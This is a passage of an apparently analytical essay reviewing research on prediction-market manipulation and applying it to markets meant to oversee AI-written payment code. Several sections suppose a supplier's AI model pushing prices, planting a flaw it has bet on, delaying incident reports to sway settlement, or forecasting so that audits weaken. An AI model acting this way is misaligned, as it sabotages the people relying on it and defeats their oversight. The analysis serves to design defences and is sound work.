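A bet with an expected return of 60 percent in ninety days may still fail to attract outside money, and *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains why. Arbitrage is trading that profits from a wrong price and so tends to correct it. Although textbook arbitrage needs no capital and carries no risk, in practice a small number of specialists do most of it with money from investors who often can't judge the trades.

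After the supplier's eighth purchase, the price implies that the code has only a 20 percent chance of failing, so the contracts that the honest traders bought for 97,041 dollars have a market value of 38,816. The traders tell a lender that they are about to make 58,000 dollars, but at the current price they have lost that much. A lender who can't read the code can't easily tell whether they are right and unlucky or wrong. The traders may be reluctant to explain their reasons, since the lender could use the information for its own benefit. If the supplier's model is known to be much more capable, the lender also has good reason to doubt the traders.

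Shleifer and Vishny model this with investors who judge specialists only by past returns. In their numerical example, an asset is certain to be worth one dollar in the end, but pessimistic traders would push its price down to 70 cents if specialists stayed out. Specialists with 20 cents of capital per unit of the asset buy it, and the price settles at 90 cents.

When the pessimism deepens, the price would fall to 80 cents if the specialists could replace their losses. If investors neither added nor withdrew money, the same equations give 77 cents. In the example, investors withdraw a further 20 cents for every dollar lost, and the price falls to just over 76 cents. The specialists now sell some of what they hold, even though buying at this price would return 31 percent, compared with 11 percent at 90 cents. Most of the fall below 80 cents in this example comes from unreplaced losses rather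 than withdrawals.

The price also becomes easier to move as specialists lose money. In the example, each further cent of selling pressure lowers it by about 1.36 cents. Unlike Shleifer and Vishny's pessimists, who are mistaken and don't choose how hard to push the price, a rich manipulator can keep pushing until its opponents' investors withdraw their money. Specialists who expect this may hold money back from the start, which leaves the first price further from the truth. In the example, they do so if the chance of the mispricing getting worse is above 35 percent.

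Honest traders in a prediction market may do better than this. They pay for their contracts in full, so a false price can't trigger a demand for more collateral, as it can in a futures market. The contracts also have a fixed settlement date. Shleifer and Vishny note that some funds don't let investors withdraw for one to three years, and that specialists with their own money could step in and reverse the fall. They doubt that enough outsiders would do so in extreme cases, because each market requires its own expertise. Traders would need a great deal of expertise in a market where the key question is whether a weak model has really found a flaw in a strong model's code.

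Limits on deposits can have a similar effect without any lenders. The blog post *prediction market manipulation* (2010) describes temperature contracts on the exchange iPredict, where prices could stay wrong for a very long time because traders could deposit only a little money. A single rich trader was probably responsible, and probably wasn't trying to manipulate the market, since nobody stood to gain from a false temperature forecast.

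### When nobody suspects a manipulator

So far, the honest traders have known what they faced. *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Huang and Shoham, 2014) studies a manipulator that the other traders may not know about. It cares only about pushing the final price as high as possible, not about money. The paper uses a market scoring rule and points out that Hanson and Oprea's result doesn't apply to it.

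The motivating case is a market on how often other researchers will cite a paper whose author is up for tenure. Suppose the payment code is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and two models can each run a test that is right 80 percent of the time. The supplier's model goes first. It runs no test, but moves the price for "safe" from 50 to 80 percent, as an honest model would after a passing test. The second model then runs its own test, and the code fails.

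If the second model assigns a 100 percent chance to the first being a manipulator, it ignores the trade and moves the price to 20 percent, which is correct given the one real test. If it assigns no chance to this, it counts one pass and one failure and leaves the price at 50 percent. If it initially assigned a 10 percent chance, it moves the price to 42 percent, and if it initially assigned a 50 percent chance, it moves the price to 27 percent.

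However, when a market has many possible manipulators, suspicion keeps some of what honest traders know out of the price. If the first model was honest and really did see a passing test, the right price is 50, but a suspicious rival still moves it to 27.

Huang and Shoham show that when a test has more than two possible results, claiming the strongest possible evidence isn't always the manipulator's best choice. A trader who suspects nothing will believe even the strongest claim, but one with some suspicion may not, because honest traders rarely have evidence that strong. In equilibrium, the manipulator picks at random among several of the strongest claims.

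It may be easier to infer what a manipulator knows if it does care about money. *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives* considers a drug company that can sell more flu vaccine if a market predicts a bad flu season. The paper finds many equilibria. In some, called separating equilibria, the company trades differently depending on what it knows, so others can still infer its information. These equilibria require exaggeration to cost a company with weak evidence more than one with strong evidence, and a rich enough participant might not care about the difference.

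For cases where nobody suspects manipulation, Huang and Shoham propose limiting how far each trade can move the price and stopping the market early. Suppose the limit is ten percentage points. A trader who moves the price by only four has evidently reached the price it thinks is right, so the others can work out what it knows. A manipulator faking an extreme opinion has further to move the price, so it keeps using its full ten points. The company stops the market once all but one of the traders have made a trade smaller than the limit, and leaves out any further change the last trader wanted to make.

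In simulations with two to four traders, stopping the market early reduced the price's error by as much as 90 percent, compared with the price the market would eventually have reached. With two traders and a small enough limit, the manipulator finished last more than 80 percent of the time in most settings. When it didn't, stopping early made almost no difference. With the best limits, fewer than ten rounds were often enough, but limits that were too small could make the price less accurate. With no manipulator, stopping early lost very little accuracy.

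The simulations assume that honest traders think only about their current trade, and that the manipulator always pretends to have the most extreme evidence. A clever manipulator that knew the stopping rule could do better. In a market with two traders, it could make one small, moderate purchase and appear to have finished, which would end the trading before its rival had traded.

The rule also works best when honest opinions are far from the extreme that the manipulator is faking, but when checking code they are often close to it. The most valuable trader in the payment code market might be the one model that has found a fatal flaw and is trying to move the price for "safe" from 70 percent to 2 percent. It would be the last to finish, and the rule would cut it off.

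## Experiments and field evidence on well-funded manipulators

The first laboratory tests of manipulation supported Hanson's view. In 2006 he, Oprea and Porter ran markets in an asset that could pay one of three amounts. Half the traders knew one amount it would not pay and half knew the other, so together they had enough information to work out the right one. Some traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. According to Deck and colleagues, the other traders allowed for this bias, and the manipulation had no effect. It helped that everyone knew the manipulators would try to push the price up.

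*Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (Oprea, Porter and colleagues, 2008) tested whether manipulators could fool people who only watch the market. Observers with no information of their own had to say whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators earned more when more observers named a target value, which was set independently of the true value. The manipulators tried to move prices, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts got worse.

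In both experiments, manipulators kept their trading profits and bore their trading losses, so trying to mislead the market cost them money. There were also several manipulators, and each would have preferred the others to bear that cost, a problem that a single dominant AI would not have.

### Manipulators who had nothing to lose

Deck and colleagues removed both restraints. Eight traders started each three-minute period with 300 units of experimental money and traded shares that paid 100 if the outcome was Black and nothing if it was White. The two outcomes were equally likely. Each trader saw a private signal, dark or light, that was right two times in three, so a dark signal doubled the odds of Black and a light one halved them. With three dark signals and five light ones, the odds of Black are one to four, so a market that combined all the signals would price the share at 20.

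Forecasters watched this market without trading in it. They divided 100 units between Black and White, and a proper scoring rule set their pay, so the split showed how confident they were.

The experiment had three treatments of twenty periods each. The baseline had only traders and forecasters, and each trader had 300 units. The second treatment gave each trader 450 units, to check whether extra money alone changed the results. The third returned to 300 units and added a manipulator with 1,200, a third of all the money in the market. The manipulator knew which event had occurred and earned money only when forecasters backed the wrong one, so losing all 1,200 units would not have reduced the manipulator's earnings. A manipulator was active in sixteen of the twenty periods, and there was never more than one at a time. The other participants knew that a manipulator might be present, but not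 when.

Average prices had a correlation of 0.69 with the price that the combined signals implied in the baseline, 0.59 when everyone had extra money, and 0.02 with manipulators. The forecasters' investments had a correlation of 0.45 with the combined signals in the baseline and 0.64 with extra money, but no significant correlation once manipulators took part. Forecasters with no earlier experience did worst. Their investments had a correlation of -0.51 with the event that occurred, so they would probably have earned more by ignoring the market and splitting their money evenly.

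The manipulators also made money, trading profitably in almost 70 percent of the periods in which they were active, although they had no reason to care about profit. The ordinary traders lost 9 percent on average. Deck and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Veiga and Vorsatz with a similar result, in which a robot that bought early and sold late, whatever the price, made a profit while the human traders lost money.

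This counts against Hanson's argument, which relies on manipulators' losses to pay for other people's research. Here the other traders lost money to the manipulator, because the manipulator was also the best-informed trader. Someone who knows that a share is worthless can sell it at 55 for the whole period. Each sale makes money, and the price stays near the middle, so forecasters learn very little from it. In one period, a manipulator kept the price flat by accepting the bids and asks that others had posted, and took part in 82 percent of the trades.

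Manipulators distorted trades much more than they distorted outstanding orders. They took part in 57 percent of trades but posted only 22 percent of the bids and asks. Even with a manipulator present, the number of outstanding bids minus outstanding asks differed significantly between Black and White periods (p = 0.043), while the average price did not (p = 0.208). The five highest-earning forecasters followed bids minus asks, and the five lowest-earning followed prices. Tila and Porter, in *Group Prediction in Information Markets With and Without Trading Information*, likewise found that forecasters do better when they see every bid, ask and trade than when they see only a price summary.

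A company with a market on its payment code could therefore learn something by watching the whole order book. But the comparison covers only eight Black and eight White periods, and Deck and colleagues ask whether a more sophisticated manipulator could exploit an observer who trusts the waiting orders.

Their experiment has other weaknesses. They ran one session per treatment, so all the evidence on manipulation comes from a single group of eight traders. They deliberately favoured the manipulators by choosing them from the better earners in earlier sessions. They also changed the manipulators' knowledge, money and pay all at once, so the results don't show which mattered most. The experiment shows that a manipulator with all these advantages can ruin a market, but not how many of them it needs.

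Even when prices remain useful, people may stop using them properly. In an experiment reported in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2019), manipulators made prices less informative, but policymakers could still have gained by following them. The policymakers often ignored the prices or even acted against them. If the supplier of the payment code mainly wants to stop the company from relying on the market, being plausibly suspected of manipulation may be enough.

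Outside the laboratory, some markets protect manipulators from losses by design. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, study markets that predict what will happen if someone takes a particular decision. If nobody takes it, the market is void and all bets are refunded, so manipulating it was free. Suppose the company runs one such market on each of two suppliers' code and deploys whichever looks safer. One supplier could bet heavily that its rival's code will fail, and get its money back if the company then rejects that code. A supplier that makes its own bad code look safe gets no refund, because the company deploys the code and the bets settle. Such markets are therefore more vulnerable to lies meant to block a decision than to lies meant to win approval.

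### Small shocks in real markets

For a long time, the field evidence on manipulation was reassuring. Camerer placed bets at a racetrack and cancelled them about twelve minutes later. By about twenty minutes after he placed them, they had no visible effect on the odds. Rhode and Strumpf placed fifteen bets on the Iowa Electronic Markets during the 2000 presidential election, and prices soon returned to their earlier levels.

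Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger test and got a different result. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, where users bet an internal currency that they could convert into donations to charity. In each market, they randomly chose whether to place a bet that raised the price by five percentage points, place one that lowered it by five, or do nothing. They then recorded prices hourly for thirty days and once more after sixty.

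The bets created a ten-point gap between the markets they pushed up and the markets they pushed down. After a week the gap was about 7.5 points, so other traders had undone 25 percent of the shock. The gap was 6.9 points after thirty days and 5.6 after sixty. Leaving out markets that had already settled, the sixty-day figure was 5.9, so more than half of the shock remained either way. The bets were tiny because Rasooly and Rozzi excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move by five points, and 200 units were worth two dollars to a charity.

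Some markets resisted much better than others:

| Market | Share of shock undone in a week | Share undone in other markets |
|---|---|---|
| Question also on Metaculus | 47% | 23% |
| Any trading in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 33% | 17% |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 31% | 16% |
| Total trading volume at or above the median | 31% | 19% |

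Only the difference for recent trading is significant at the 5 percent level. The differences for Metaculus, traders and comments are significant at 10 percent, and the one for total volume is not significant. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so popular questions may resist manipulation for some other reason. But the pattern agrees with their model, in which traders who see a price move can't tell whether it reflects real information, so they shift their beliefs towards the new price. An independent forecast on Metaculus gives them less reason to do this.

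In the model, a price may also fail to recover fully even when nobody learns from it, because traders bet against the move only up to the amount of risk they will accept. In one simulation, eleven risk-averse traders held widely different beliefs, and an outsider pushed the price from 50 to 55. The price recovered by only about 40 percent. When the traders adopted the market price as their own belief, the price did not recover at all.

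Manifold's markets are small and their users were not playing for cash, which limits what the first experiment can show. Rasooly and Rozzi partly addressed this with a second experiment on 110 markets whose currency users could exchange for dollars. They moved each price by four points, at an average cost of $15.72. Prices again recovered, perhaps faster than before, but a gap remained on each of the six days with complete data. Among markets with recent trading, the share of the price change that was reversed was similar in the two experiments, at 43 percent with dollars and 51 percent without.

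Neither experiment included a market as large as one on a presidential election. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that a five-point shock would last longer there, because it would cost more to reverse and because traders would take such an expensive bet more seriously. They also think very large shocks would fade faster than small ones, since traders would find them less credible. Both ideas are untested. The second matters for the payment code because it implies that a supplier who needs to move the price from 20 to 80 would have more trouble keeping it there than one who needs to move it from 45 to 52.

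### Two large election traders

People with political motives have tried to move market prices. The blog post *When Predictions Become News* quotes an email that a party's headquarters sent to its members before the Berlin state election of 1999. The party wanted them to buy its contracts because a newspaper was printing the market prices every day and many readers took them for opinion polls.

A more serious attempt at manipulation may have occurred in 2012 on Intrade, then the largest exchange for bets on the US presidential election. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2015) examined every trade by its 6,300 accounts. One anonymous trader supplied about a quarter of the money bet on Mitt Romney over the two years of trading, and a third of the money bet on him in the last two weeks.

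On the afternoon of Election Day, Intrade had bids for more than 40,000 Romney contracts at 28 to 30 percent and offers to sell more than 35,000 Obama contracts at 70 to 71. Anyone who wanted to push Obama's price above 71 had to buy all of those Obama contracts first. That would have cost well over $100,000 that evening, and traders could not transfer new money to the exchange at short notice. Obama's price hardly moved on Intrade for hours while it rose on the rival exchange Betfair. The large trader spent more than $375,000 in ninety minutes to hold the Intrade price, then withdrew at about nine o'clock, and Obama's price there quickly jumped to Betfair's level. The trader lost $6.9 million in total.

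In an attempt two weeks earlier, a single large order pushed Romney from just under 41 to almost 49, but the price quickly fell back, according to *When Predictions Become News*. The buyer's identity is still unconfirmed. A sudden jump invites other traders to bet against it. A large block of waiting orders at a believable price is harder to notice, because it only keeps the price from moving, and most people watching one exchange would not know to expect a move.

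The wall also shows that a sophisticated manipulator can distort the outstanding orders, a possibility Deck and colleagues left open. An observer who ignored Intrade's price and counted the bids and asks, as their best forecasters had done, would have been misled by the waiting orders, which made demand for Romney look enormous.

Nobody has established the trader's motive. Rothschild and Sethi rule out arbitrage against Betfair, because Romney's contracts were cheaper there and an arbitrageur would have bought them on that exchange. A hedge against stock market losses also looks unlikely because, unlike in earlier elections, stock prices didn't fall on good news for Obama. The trader may have believed Romney would win and found Betfair hard to use, especially from the United States. Rothschild and Sethi think it more plausible that the trader aimed to keep up donations, morale and turnout,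 for which seven million dollars is a small sum in a campaign that cost 2.6 billion. They doubt that this worked, because anyone could see that Intrade's prices differed from Betfair's.

In 2024 a French trader bet about 45 million dollars on Donald Trump at Polymarket and temporarily raised the price. The *Wall Street Journal* asked whether this was an influence campaign. According to *When Predictions Become News*, the trader had commissioned private polls and seems to have been trying to make money. That would make him closer to Kyle's insider than to a manipulator. The post's author takes consulting fees from an investor in Kalshi, so he has some interest in the innocent explanation, but it would be strange to pay for private polls only to get publicity. Trump's victory doesn't show which explanation is right, since a manipulator can also back the winner.

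These two cases are weak evidence about how often manipulation succeeds, because nobody knows what the prices would have been without the large traders, and Betfair is only a rough guide. They do show that one account can hold a price in a busy, well-known market for several hours, which is long enough to influence the company with the payment code if it makes its decision within those hours.

### How distortion grows with a trader's share of the money

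Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated a market with one large trader, whom they call a whale, and 100 smaller ones. The true chance of the event drifts at random. In every round, each small trader receives a noisy signal of it, mixes this with their previous opinion, and places an order that depends on their budget and their taste for risk. The price then moves according to

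mₜ₊₁ = mₜ + λ · Dₜ/Kₜ,

where m is the price, D is the demand to buy minus the demand to sell, K is the total volume of orders, and λ is the largest step the price can take in one round. The whale ignores all signals and always values the contract at the same wrong price, W.

A trader with budget B who values the contract at V places an order proportional to B(V − m). The price stops moving when these orders cancel out. If the whale has a share ρ of the money and the other traders are right on average about the true chance η, this happens when

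(1 − ρ)(η − m) + ρ(W − m) = 0, or m − η = ρ(W − η).

The error in the price is therefore the whale's share of the money times the whale's error. Suppose the payment code has a 20 percent chance of surviving ninety days, and the supplier's model trades as if the chance were 80 percent. With a tenth of the money, the model raises the price to 26, and with four tenths, to 44. Even if it traded as if survival were certain, it would need three quarters of all the money to raise the price to 80.

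Smart and colleagues report that the whale needed about 40 percent of the money to cause a meaningful error. That figure is not a general safety margin, because the whale's valuation in those runs was only ten points too high. By the formula, even 40 percent of the money then shifts the price by just four points, which is easy to miss in a noisy simulation. A whale with a tenth of the money and a valuation 60 points too high would shift the price by six points.

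Smart and colleagues call traders stubborn if they give more weight to their old opinion than to new signals. The more stubborn the traders are, the more slowly the price recovers from an error. In runs without a whale, though, the market tracked the truth well until the average trader gave more than 80 percent of the weight to the old opinion.

Herding does more harm. Suppose the small traders aren't stubborn, but give a weight h to the current market price and only the rest to their own signal. Solving the same equations for a price at rest gives

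m − η = (W − η) · ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)(1 − h)).

If the supplier's model has 30 percent of the money in the payment code market, the price settles at 38 without herding. It settles at 48 if the other traders give half their weight to the price, and at 69 if they give it nine tenths. In that last case, the other traders still have 70 percent of the money but use most of their influence to repeat the whale's opinion. In the simulations, mild and moderate herding made little difference to how quickly prices recovered, but when traders followed the price completely, it swung back and forth and recovered more slowly.

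Well-informed small traders profited from the whale in the simulation, whereas the manipulators in the laboratory experiment took the other traders' money. This is probably because Smart and colleagues' whale is mistaken, while the laboratory manipulators knew the truth. The simulated whale also has no outside stake, ignores how its own orders affect the price, and doesn't time its trades. A capable AI model would trade more skilfully, so the formula may understate what a manipulator with a given share of the money can achieve.

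### Which protections an oversight market would have

A manipulated price is easier to correct when people can compare it with another estimate. Manifold's markets tended to recover faster when Metaculus had a forecast on the same question, and Betfair's prices showed that Intrade's were abnormal. A market on one supplier's code has no other estimate to compare with unless the company pays for one. The company could run a second market with different traders who can't see the first, or commission an audit and publish the result as a probability.

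AI traders would supply plenty of trading, but that would not guarantee that prices recover quickly. On Manifold, the markets with recent trading recovered fastest, yet bots that look for wrong prices already did a large part of the trading there, and more than half of the average shock remained after sixty days. Even fast traders can correct a price only if they have some reason to think it is wrong.

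Many AI models may have no such reason. A market full of models that nearly copy the price, as GPT-4.5 appeared to do, would resemble the simulation with heavy herding. Hiding the price from the weaker models until they have read the code and committed to a forecast would probably help more than adding models of the same kind.

In an oversight market, as in the 2006 experiment, everybody knows which outcome the manipulator favors, since the supplier wants its code to look safe. But the trading losses that made manipulation expensive in the experiment don't restrain the supplier in the same way. Its fee can cover them, and the model that wrote the code may have better information than anyone about whether the code is flawed, in which case it may not lose money at all.

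Of these studies, the one by Deck and colleagues comes closest to a market with a dominant AI, and it is the only one in which the market failed completely. A dominant AI might hold much more than a third of the money. But the result comes from one laboratory session with eight traders and four manipulators. Repeating the experiment with AI models as traders would cost very little.

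## When a trader can change the event or the source that settles the bet

The manipulators discussed so far tried to make the price wrong, but a trader who can influence the event doesn't need to. Suppose the market puts the chance of a serious flaw in the payment code at 20 percent. A model with access to the code buys contracts that pay if a flaw appears, then plants one. The price rises to 90 percent, which is now accurate, but the company's customers are worse off than if the market had never opened.

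If a trader bets on an event and then causes it through sabotage, honest traders can't correct this by betting against the saboteur, because they would lose. The company has to make sure that causing the event costs the saboteur more than the market pays for it.

### What a saboteur can earn

Suppose planting the flaw costs the model 5,000 dollars, counting its effort and the risk of getting caught, and raises the chance of a flaw from 20 to 90 percent. Each contract it holds gains 70 cents in expected value. Sabotage is profitable once the model holds more than 5,000/0.7, or about 7,143 contracts.

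Under a logarithmic market scoring rule, the model profits most by moving the price to the probability the event will have after the sabotage. Its expected profit is then b times the relative entropy between the new price and the old one, as for any trader under this rule, minus the cost of the sabotage. With b at 10,000 dollars, the model buys 35,835 contracts for 20,794 dollars and expects to make 11,457, or 6,457 after paying for the sabotage. If it bought the contracts and left the code alone, it would lose 13,627 dollars on average.

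A larger b makes a false price more expensive to create, but it raises the reward for sabotage in the same proportion. If b were about 2,600, enough to pay for a 500-dollar reading of the code, a saboteur could earn about 3,000 dollars before costs. Sabotage would then be profitable if it cost 50 dollars, but not if it cost 5,000.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, ask what happens when every trader can influence the event. Their example is a market inside a company on whether a project will finish on time. Trader i starts with its own belief and chooses an amount of manipulation, mᵢ, which shifts the log-odds of success up or down. Manipulation costs c(mᵢ), which rises ever faster as the shift gets larger and is the same in both directions. If πᵢ is the trader's final belief, p the price and Aᵢ the trader's aversion to risk, their condition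 for the best choice simplifies to

c′(mᵢ) = (πᵢ − p)/Aᵢ.

Traders who can affect the outcome work for success if they bet on it and work to prevent it if they bet against it. Much of this effort cancels out and is wasted. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that, with two equally risk-averse traders, the net effect raises the chance of success when the price is below 50 percent and lowers it when the price is above 50 percent. A given shift in log-odds changes the probability most near 50 percent, so the trader whose belief is closer to 50 percent has more to gain from such a shift.

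Suppose the price of a bet on a flaw in the payment code ends up at 20 percent, when one model puts the probability of a flaw at 40 percent and the other puts it at 8.6 percent. If the cost of manipulation rises with the square of the effort, the model betting on a flaw puts 1.75 times as much effort into manipulation as the model betting against one. Flaws in good code are unlikely, so a market on them would tend to make them more common.

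The damage could be worse than in this model, where helping and harming are equally easy and everyone can do both. Breaking code is usually much easier than making it safe. A dominant participant might also be the only trader with access to the code, and then nobody could offset what it does.

Traders who share control of the event may collude without communicating. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) studies two traders who each trade once and then vote, using a contract that pays the average vote. For example, two models might each have to approve or reject the payment code. The contract pays one dollar if both approve, 50 cents if one does, and nothing if neither does. The price starts at 50 cents. Under the logarithmic rule, if the first model moves the price to 80 cents or less, the second does best by moving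 it to one dollar and approving. If the first moves it above 80 cents, the second earns more by moving it back to 50 cents and rejecting.

So if the second model is likely enough to trade, the first stops at exactly 80 or 20, depending only on which way it expects the second to lean. With b at $10,000 and a price of 80, the first model makes $4,700 and the second makes $2,231, which uses up the company's entire subsidy. The final price predicts the votes perfectly, although the second model's vote has nothing to do with what it knows about the code. The first model gives an honest estimate only when the second will probably stay out of the market. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, which uses a quadratic scoring rule, the chance of the second trader staying out has to be above 95 percent.

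### Moving the number that settles the bet

A trader who can't change an event may still be able to change the measurement that settles the bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) examined a Polymarket contract that paid one dollar if Bitcoin's price was at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as at the start. Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges, supplied the price at the start and end. Someone holding "up" contracts could buy Bitcoin on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in the last few seconds and push the price up just long enough to raise the closing reading and win.

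In the median window, traders exchanged about 105,000 contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million worth of Bitcoin on Binance. A trader could change the outcome even in a market as large as Bitcoin's, because the push only has to last a few seconds and Bitcoin's median move over five minutes was less than 0.07 percent. After the contract launched on February 12, 2026, net buying or selling on Binance in the last ten seconds of a window was about 50 percent higher than before any such contracts existed. The increase was 3.9 times as large in windows where the contract was still near even odds. About a tenth of the final price move reversed within ten seconds, and about a quarter did in the near-even windows, whereas a move caused by real news would have lasted.

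Dai and colleagues looked for the windows most likely to contain manipulation by dividing the net order flow in each window's last ten seconds by the typical flow in the window's earlier ten-second intervals. They labelled the top tenth, 1,613 windows, as manipulated. This measure uses neither the contract's price nor its outcome. When a push in these windows went against a side that the market had given at least a 90 percent chance of winning, that side lost 34 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for such a side in the other windows.

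Hedging by Polymarket's market makers, an explanation Dai and colleagues considered, fits the pushes poorly. The pushes often overturned contracts that were almost decided, when a market maker had almost nothing left to hedge. The buying also came in one burst at the end, whereas the market makers' exposure had built up gradually.

They counted 821 wallets as manipulators because each had traded in at least five manipulated windows and made at least $2,000 in them. Together these wallets gained $8.2 million in two months, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million and market makers lost $0.6 million. These totals are weaker evidence than the order flow, because wallets chosen for their profits are bound to show a gain as a group, and some may just have been lucky. The wallets roughly broke even in the other windows, but lucky traders would have done so too.

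The pushes also hurt people who trade only Bitcoin, by making its price less informative. In Dai and colleagues' model, Bitcoin dealers can't tell a late push from an informed trade, so they react less to both. Ordinary contract buyers also lose, even if they never trade with a manipulator. In one example, a contract they buy at even odds pays out only 47 percent of the time.

A longer window helped. At the closes where Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract settled, the extra order flow was only about 7 percent, with no detectable reversal afterwards. In August 2026, Polymarket also began settling the five-minute contract on an average price, which from August 14 covered the last sixty seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moves the settlement price by only a sixth as much. The table gives the share of windows won by the side the market thought less likely, for the 79 days before the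 change and 79 days after it:

| Market's confidence in the favorite | Before: normal windows | Before: push against favorite | After: normal windows | After: push against favorite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 40% | 66% | 46% | 24% |
| 60–70% | 32% | 59% | 33% | 16% |
| 70–80% | 19% | 49% | 24% | 23% |
| 80–90% | 10% | 49% | 13% | 12% |
| 90–100% | 0.7% | 27% | 2.0% | 2.5% |

The comparison isn't exact, because Dai and colleagues measured confidence ten seconds before the close in the first period and sixty seconds before it in the second. But late order flow also stopped concentrating in windows where the odds were nearly even. This is the best evidence that the earlier pushes were deliberate, because traders stopped making them where they were no longer profitable. Dai and colleagues found little sign that manipulators had adapted by spreading their trades over the full minute.

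A market on the payment code would have the same weakness if it settled on the number of open incidents at midnight on day ninety. A model could win by delaying one report for an hour. Settling on the whole ninety-day record would prevent this, but not if the same model wrote all the reports.

### Settlement by token vote

Polymarket settled disputes through a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token vote on what happened. In March 2025 it settled a market on whether Donald Trump would secure a minerals agreement with Ukraine by the end of the month. About 7 million dollars was at stake. According to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over resolving disputed $7 million Trump-Ukraine market*, the market was settled as "yes", although nobody had confirmed a deal.

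The social media account Wu Blockchain alleged that one holder cast 5 million tokens from three accounts, about a quarter of the votes. ForkLog (2025) repeats the allegation from the same source, so it adds no independent support. The news site cryptonewz (2025) identifies one large voter with about 1.3 million tokens and reports that UMA's supporters deny there was an attack.

If 5 million tokens were a quarter of the votes, there were about 20 million in all. To outvote the other 15 million, a buyer would need more than 15 million tokens, which would cost over 7 million dollars at any token price above 47 cents. But a holder with a quarter of the votes wins a simple majority if just over a third of the others agree. The holder can also sell the tokens afterwards, so a corrupt verdict costs only the value the tokens lose in the meantime. And the holder can use the same tokens to vote on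 other disputes, so the money at stake may be much more than one market's bets.

It is unclear whether anybody bought this verdict. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* notes that none of the participants seems to have made much money. According to cryptonewz, Polymarket said the market had settled too soon but refused refunds. Even an honest mistake of this kind changes what a price measures, because traders who expect the voters to say "yes" will bet on the vote rather than on the deal.

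### When the forecast chooses the action

In a decision market, the company chooses an action using traders' forecasts for each option. As in the earlier markets on two suppliers' code, bets on the rejected action never settle. Chen, Kash and colleagues point out in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that an expert may therefore prefer the action on which it can earn the most, even if another action is better.

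Suppose the company will deploy whichever of two suppliers' code is more likely to work. The market correctly gives supplier A an 80 percent chance. It gives supplier B a 50 percent chance, but one expert knows that the true chance is 70 percent. If the expert honestly raises B to 70, the company deploys A's code and the expert earns nothing. If the expert also falsely lowers A to 60, the company deploys B's code. With b at 10,000 dollars, the expert expects to earn 823 dollars on B and loses nothing by lowering A, because the bets on A never settle.

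A decision market is strictly proper if an honest forecast earns more in expectation than any other. *Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) cites a theorem by Chen and colleagues that this holds if and only if the company chooses at random and gives every action some chance, a condition called full support. The company then divides the payment for the chosen action by the probability of choosing it. An action with a 1 percent chance pays a hundred times as much when the company takes it, so each forecast has the same expected payment whatever the other forecasts are. In the example, the expert now expects 823 dollars for being honest about B and loses 915 by lying about A.

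Random choice is expensive when one of the actions is dangerous. Suppose B's code has a 90 percent chance of a flaw that would cost customers 10 million dollars. Deploying it 1 percent of the time costs an average of 90,000 dollars per decision. Deploying it one time in a million reduces that to 9 dollars, but payments on B are multiplied by a million. A trader who raised the estimated chance that B works from 50 to 70 percent would owe about 5.1 billion dollars if the company deployed the code and it failed. No trader could pay that, and a trader who can't pay the full amount no longer has a reason to be honest.

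The company must also be willing to deploy the dangerous code when the draw selects it. If traders expect the company to back out, they will treat the probability of deployment as zero, and the original problem returns. If deployment could do irreversible harm, any probability high enough to reward honesty may be too high to accept.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge* finds an exception when forecasters report simultaneously. Because they can't see each other's reports, they can't be sure which action the company will take. Under certain technical conditions, that uncertainty lets the company follow the forecasts without randomizing. A dominant model might remove the uncertainty by predicting the other reports.

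In a later article, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe another option, which is to ask one expert to recommend an action. An expert paid a share of the company's gains would want to recommend the best one, so the company wouldn't need to take bad actions at random. But the company would give up the independent forecasts that might expose a bad recommendation.

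It also fails if the expert has a large stake of its own, a problem that *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) addresses. Suppose the company deploys the payment code if the supplier's model reports at most a 5 percent chance of a flaw, and the model gains a million dollars from deployment. As in the first Brier example, reporting 5 percent when its actual estimate is 20 percent raises its expected penalty by only 0.0225, the square of the gap. To outweigh the million-dollar gain, the company would have to charge more than 44 million dollars per point of penalty. If the model's actual estimate were 6 percent, the charge would have to exceed 10 billion dollars per point, because reporting 5 percent would raise the expected penalty by only 0.0001.

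### Forecasts that change what they predict

A lone expert can profit from influencing the event even if it has no bets and no outside stake. Suppose a model forecasts whether an audit will find a serious flaw in the payment code. If the forecast is 40 percent, the company pays for a normal audit, which has a 40 percent chance of finding one, but if the forecast is 5 percent, the company cuts the audit so much that the chance falls to 5 percent.

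Both forecasts are accurate once the company has responded to them. A forecast r that makes itself true in this way has an expected Brier penalty of r(1 − r), which is 0.24 at 40 percent and 0.0475 at 5 percent. The model therefore scores better by forecasting 5 percent, even though the flaw is then more likely to stay in the code. The scoring rule rewards it for making the result more predictable, regardless of the effect on the company. Once the company has cut the audit, other forecasters can't profit by correcting the 5 percent figure, because it is right.

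The company could hide the forecast in randomly chosen cases, audit those cases normally, and pay the model only for its forecasts in them. The model would then have no financial reason to influence the audit. But the company would sometimes have to ignore a warning it had paid for.

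## Bets settled by human judgement or by other models' reports

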